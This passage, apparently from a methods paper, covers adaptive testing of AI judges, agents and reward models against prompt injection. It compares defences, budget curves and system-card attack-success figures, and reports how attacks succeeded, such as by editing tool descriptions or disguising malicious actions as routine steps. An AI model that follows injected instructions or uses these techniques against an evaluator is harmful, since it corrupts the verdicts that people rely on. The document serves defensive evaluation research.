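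| He and colleagues | Separate search for each defence | 200 attempts | MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | Separate search for each defence | 10 rounds | SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | One handwritten text aimed at Progent | No search | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

A fair comparison of defences needs a separate search for attacks against each one. AttriGuard and MELON looked equally good under fixed attacks, but their results differed by 75 percentage points when the attacks were tuned to each defence. Du and colleagues tuned their attacks only to RATION, then replayed the same texts on seven other defences. They acknowledge that this may understate how weak the others are. Tool Filter let through 14.5% of the attacks, compared with 15.7% for RATION, but none of them were tuned to Tool Filter.

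Good results for defences that control an agent's actions may not carry over to judges. In *APEX* (2026), a defence that checks each action just before it takes effect stopped every adaptive attack on three kinds of agent tool. But the paper's threat model excludes cases where the user has authorised a reply and the attacker influences only its content. He et al. also exclude attacks that lead an agent to write a biased paper review. An undeserved mark from a judge is this kind of harm, so even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a defence protects a judge.

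### Checking the attack and its successes

An attack's low success rate means little unless the same attack has been shown to work without the defence. Du and colleagues wrote one text by hand to get past RATION, and it succeeded 0.6% of the time. With no defence, it succeeded 9.0% of the time, while the fixed attacks succeeded 42.3% of the time. The 0.6% was therefore mostly due to a weak attack.

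Narisetty and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own test. Their adaptive text disguised the malicious action as a routine step, which may have made the agent less likely to carry it out. Testing the same text on the undefended agent would have helped settle this, but they ran only the standard attack there. One of their three task groups was also uninformative, because attacks on it never succeeded even without a defence. On the other two, Progent cut the standard attack's average success rate from about 39% to 6%.

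The undefended version of a judge with a filter is the same judge without the filter. If the protection comes from extra training, the undefended version is the model before that training. A judge with no defence needs a different check, such as running the attack on another judge known to be weak.

Testers should then try each successful text again in fresh runs, because a weak essay submitted 100 times may pass once by luck. The web-agent benchmark reran each selected page three times and determined the outcome from web addresses, agent actions and server logs instead of another model's judgment.

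Whether a lucky pass counts as a failure of the system depends on the threat model. If the queries are practice runs and the student can submit only once, it should not count, because a pass in practice is useless unless it recurs in the real submission. If the student may resubmit and keep the best mark, it should count.

For an attack to count as a success, the evaluator's verdict must also be wrong. In mathematics, testers can check the verdict against a known answer. For essays and papers, experts should grade the original and revised versions without knowing which is which. They should also check a random sample of the attacks scored as failures, to catch any that succeeded.

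### Success at each budget

Let $T_i$ be the number of queries the attacker needs to find a confirmed success on item $i$, with $T_i = \infty$ if the search never finds one. For $N$ items, the budget curve is

$$S(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[T_i \le b]$$

An attack-success curve gives the share of items broken within $b$ queries. Testers can compute the whole curve from one long search per item, so reporting results at 1, 10 and 100 queries takes no more queries than reporting only the result at 100.

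The median number of queries is a poor substitute, because it usually covers only the items that the attacker broke. In tests by He and colleagues on Gemini 2.5, the attacker broke 6.6% of the items defended by AttriGuard and 29.5% of those defended by PromptArmor. But the median was 6.5 queries for AttriGuard and 21.5 for PromptArmor, so ranking the defences by median would wrongly make AttriGuard the easier one to break.

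They also extended the budget from 200 to 500 attempts. Success against MELON rose from 82.0% to 90.2%, while success against AttriGuard stayed at 6.6%. A flat curve is reassuring, but it may mean only that this search method can't find better attacks. In Deep and colleagues' tests, two defences held for more than 200 rounds and then leaked almost everything.

Each point on the curve also needs an interval. If the attacker breaks a share $p$ of $n$ items, the Wilson interval, which works well even when $p$ is small, is

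$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. AttriGuard's 6.6% is 4 items out of 61, which gives an interval from about 3% to 16%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a school tests an essay judge protected by a filter. The test uses 200 essays that two examiners have failed and counts an undeserved pass as the harm. On honest essays, the judge agrees with the examiners 92% of the time without the filter and 91% with it.

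A list of 30 fixed attacks gets 3 of the 200 essays passed. The school then runs a search that knows how the filter works, sees every mark and stops at the first pass. A success counts only if the essay passes again in at least two of three fresh runs and both examiners still fail it. Without the filter, the search gets 150 essays passed within 100 queries, so the attack works. With the filter, the results are:

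| Queries per essay | Passes found by the search | Confirmed successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 10 | 24 | 18 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| 100 | 57 | 46 | 23% | 17.7% to 29.3% |

Seven of the 57 passes found within 100 queries did not recur in the fresh runs. In four more cases, the examiners decided that the revised essay now deserved to pass.

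The school can claim that an attacker who knew the filter and saw every mark got 23% of failing essays to pass within 100 queries, with an interval from 18% to 29%. Attackers could still succeed more than 29% of the time by using a better search, because the interval only accounts for the choice of essays. The test also didn't measure success with 1,000 queries or on other kinds of writing.

They are still enough for some decisions. If the school can tolerate undeserved passes on at most 5% of failing essays, the judge is unsuitable for students who get ten practice marks, because the whole interval at ten queries lies above 5%. The fixed list alone would have given an estimate of 1.5%. The school could allow no practice marks, but students could still practise on a different judge, so the school should test attacks developed on other judges before relying on the 2% figure.

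### How AI developers report repeated attempts

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, now often report how often attacks succeed when the attacker gets more than one attempt. The figures below are for AI agents, not judges.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 |
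| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last two rows come from the system card that Schneier quotes. Only those two rows use the same test and so allow a direct comparison between models.

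The Opus 4.5 curve shows why readers need success rates at several attempt counts. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would grow to about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported rate at ten attempts, 33.6%, is close to that prediction, but the rate at 100, 63%, is far below it. The two points for Opus 5 are not enough to predict its success rate at 100 attempts.

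Results also vary with what the agent is doing, so an average across settings can hide large differences. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, and added safeguards lowered it only to 57.1%.

A test that allows repeated attempts can still be static. TechFeed describes the newer Gray Swan benchmark as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, so its 15 attempts seem to come from a stored collection instead of a search against each model. Developers should say whether they used stored or adaptive attacks. One of Anthropic's system cards lists its results on a fixed benchmark separately from those for adaptive attackers.

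Some published figures are easy to misread because they give the share of attempts that succeed, not the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. In a test with 100 such environments, that rate would mean 140 successful attacks out of 10,000, which could all occur in two environments or be spread across all 100.

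A figure for Claude Fable 5 carries a similar risk. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on the model in coding, notes 200 attempts per scenario, and compares the rate with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. But VentureBeat reports 2.09% as the rate for single attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards. The 0.41% is therefore probably a per-attempt rate too, and the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts could be much higher.

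OpenAI has also published per-attempt averages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks by the company's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time when they arrived in content the agent processed, and about 0.05% when they came directly from the user. OpenAI calls the later GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. To use that comparison, an operator would need to know how both models perform over as many attempts as a real attacker would get.

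### What to hold back, release and retest

Developers improve an evaluator by looking at its failures, so they can end up fitting it to the test. A credible test should therefore withhold some items and attacks from them until the final run. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.8, where professional attackers worked on 129 web environments held out from training, according to VentureBeat.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule for zero successes, the true success rate for similar attackers and scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. If these are the same environments, they will also become less informative as developers use the results to choose between versions of a model.

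Other material should be public. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to release their code and make their defences easy to query, because outsiders may find what the developers missed. For an evaluator, a useful release would include the prompt, parser, defence, search code and complete logs. The held-back items can stay private, and an independent group can run new attacks on them. This proposed division works only if the operator doesn't rely on a secret prompt for security.

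A credible test must repeat the attack search after any change to the evaluator. When Du and colleagues searched for attacks against RATION, every successful search edited the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do. Their threat model treated those descriptions as trusted, but the benchmark let the attacker change them. They added a safeguard that restores the original descriptions, then optimised the attacks again. The success rates of the two searches fell from 12.0% and 15.7% to 1.2% each. Replaying the old attacks would have shown only that the safeguard stopped those particular texts.

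The retrained web detector had no such test. Its fall to zero was measured on the benchmark's fixed pages, which were the kind it had trained on. A new search against the retrained detector might have found pages that it missed. A judge should be retested whenever its model version, prompt, parser or voting rule changes, and whenever a new family of attacks is discovered.

### Extra requirements for rankers and reward models

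A ranker's test should include the retriever and the other documents, because both affect the result. In the tests on Amazon listings described earlier, the attack that looked strongest without the retriever did worst with it. Testers should try the attack on many queries, against both strong and weak competitors, and with several sellers attacking at once, though tests with several adaptive sellers are still only a proposal. They should report the attacker's position, how far honest documents fall, and whether users still see the best ones.

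Testers should evaluate a reward model with training runs as well as direct attacks. Before training, they can estimate the exposure of each kind of worthless answer, as Lyu and colleagues did. They should then train the policy several times with different random seeds, because training collapse can vary from run to run. Throughout training, they should check quality independently alongside the reward, with people reading samples of the highest-reward answers.

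Such a test should use as many verdicts as the planned training run. If the real run will use a million verdicts, a test that stops at 10,000 could end before the policy finds a flaw. A direct search for high-scoring gibberish can reveal weaknesses early, but it cannot replace a full-length test.

### Objections to adaptive testing

Adaptive testing is expensive. A study by He and colleagues tested only 61 tasks for this reason, since each attempt meant running an agent through a whole task. Querying a judge is usually cheaper. The search in the worked example needs at most 20,000 verdicts per version of the judge, or $200 at one cent each. Expert time costs more; Nasr and colleagues' contest offered $20,000 in prizes.

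If the static list of attacks already breaks more items than the operator can accept, testers can stop there and save the money they would have spent hiring people to break more. Human attackers are worth paying for when an evaluator has passed every other test and its verdicts have serious consequences. A conference that rejects papers based on a judge's score needs a more demanding test than a teacher who uses a judge for practice feedback.

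Another objection is that the attackers in these tests know too much. For example, He and colleagues gave their attacker the user's task and the defence's design and responses, but they consider such an attacker unlikely in practice and included it as a stress test. That is reasonable, provided nobody presents the result as a forecast. An author who gets one verdict from a hidden reviewer has a much harder task than an attacker who can search over 200 attempts, and a separate test should measure what that author could do.

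But limiting an attacker's access doesn't always offer much protection. In the web-agent benchmark, pages that had compromised one model also worked against two others with the same defences, succeeding 84% to 95% of the time on average without further search. This is an easy case for transfer, because even unrefined pages worked about 90% of the time on the original model when it had no defence. Many of the people and models with a reason to attack a judge also get feedback from the judge itself.

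Adaptive tests are also hard to reproduce because searches involve chance, attackers differ in skill, and companies change their models. He and colleagues saw results vary between runs even with randomness set as low as possible, perhaps because providers route requests to different systems. The variation may be small for a fixed set of attacks. Over five runs, the standard deviation of RATION's success rates was at most 0.5 percentage points, but that figure doesn't measure how much the results would change if the search were repeated.

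Testers should repeat the search for attacks from different starting points, and publish the logs and the version of every model. Another team can check a reported success by submitting the saved attack text, as long as the evaluator still exists, but checking a reported failure requires repeating the search. Testing an open-weight judge alongside a commercial one would give later researchers a fixed model to test, although its results might not match the commercial judge's.

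Published attacks can also help people cheat. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their search methods, but argue that keeping them private would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. Evaluators face this risk too, since authors seem to have copied the hidden instructions that Lin found in manuscripts. A sensible compromise is to warn the operator first, publish the method and success rates, and withhold the exact attack texts until the operator has had time to respond. Some attackers will rebuild the texts from the method, but this takes more effort than copying them.

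The last objection is that an adaptive test has no natural end, because somebody could always try one more idea. The test therefore can't prove that no attack exists, but it can support a claim about a stated attacker and budget. Safe makers similarly rate a safe by how long it resists skilled people with particular tools.

The budget should still be generous. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. Those testing an evaluator could decide in advance to use several times the budget a real attacker could have, then continue until doubling it breaks almost no further items. No study has established the right multiple, so testers should report the whole curve of items broken against budget.

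### The proper use of static suites

Static suites remain useful for jobs that need speed or identical inputs. An operator can run one after every software update to catch mistakes, such as a filter that has stopped loading or a prompt that has lost its warning. Researchers can run the same attacks on two versions of a judge and see which verdicts changed. Attacks from the suite can also be starting points for an adaptive search, and any that succeed count against a claim of robustness as much as other successful attacks do.

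Static suites also measure resistance to people who copy attacks without testing them. The people who wrote the manuscripts that Lin found probably belong to this group. Nasr and colleagues still consider the detectors they beat useful for stopping unsophisticated attempts. A static suite can measure that benefit if it contains attacks that such people currently use.

Attack suites need regular replacement. According to TechFeed, the newer Gray Swan benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it, meaning almost all its attacks failed and it could no longer distinguish between models. Operators can keep old attacks to check that past weaknesses have not returned, but should report the results separately. Otherwise a growing stock of obsolete attacks will lower the average attack success rate even if the evaluator has not improved.
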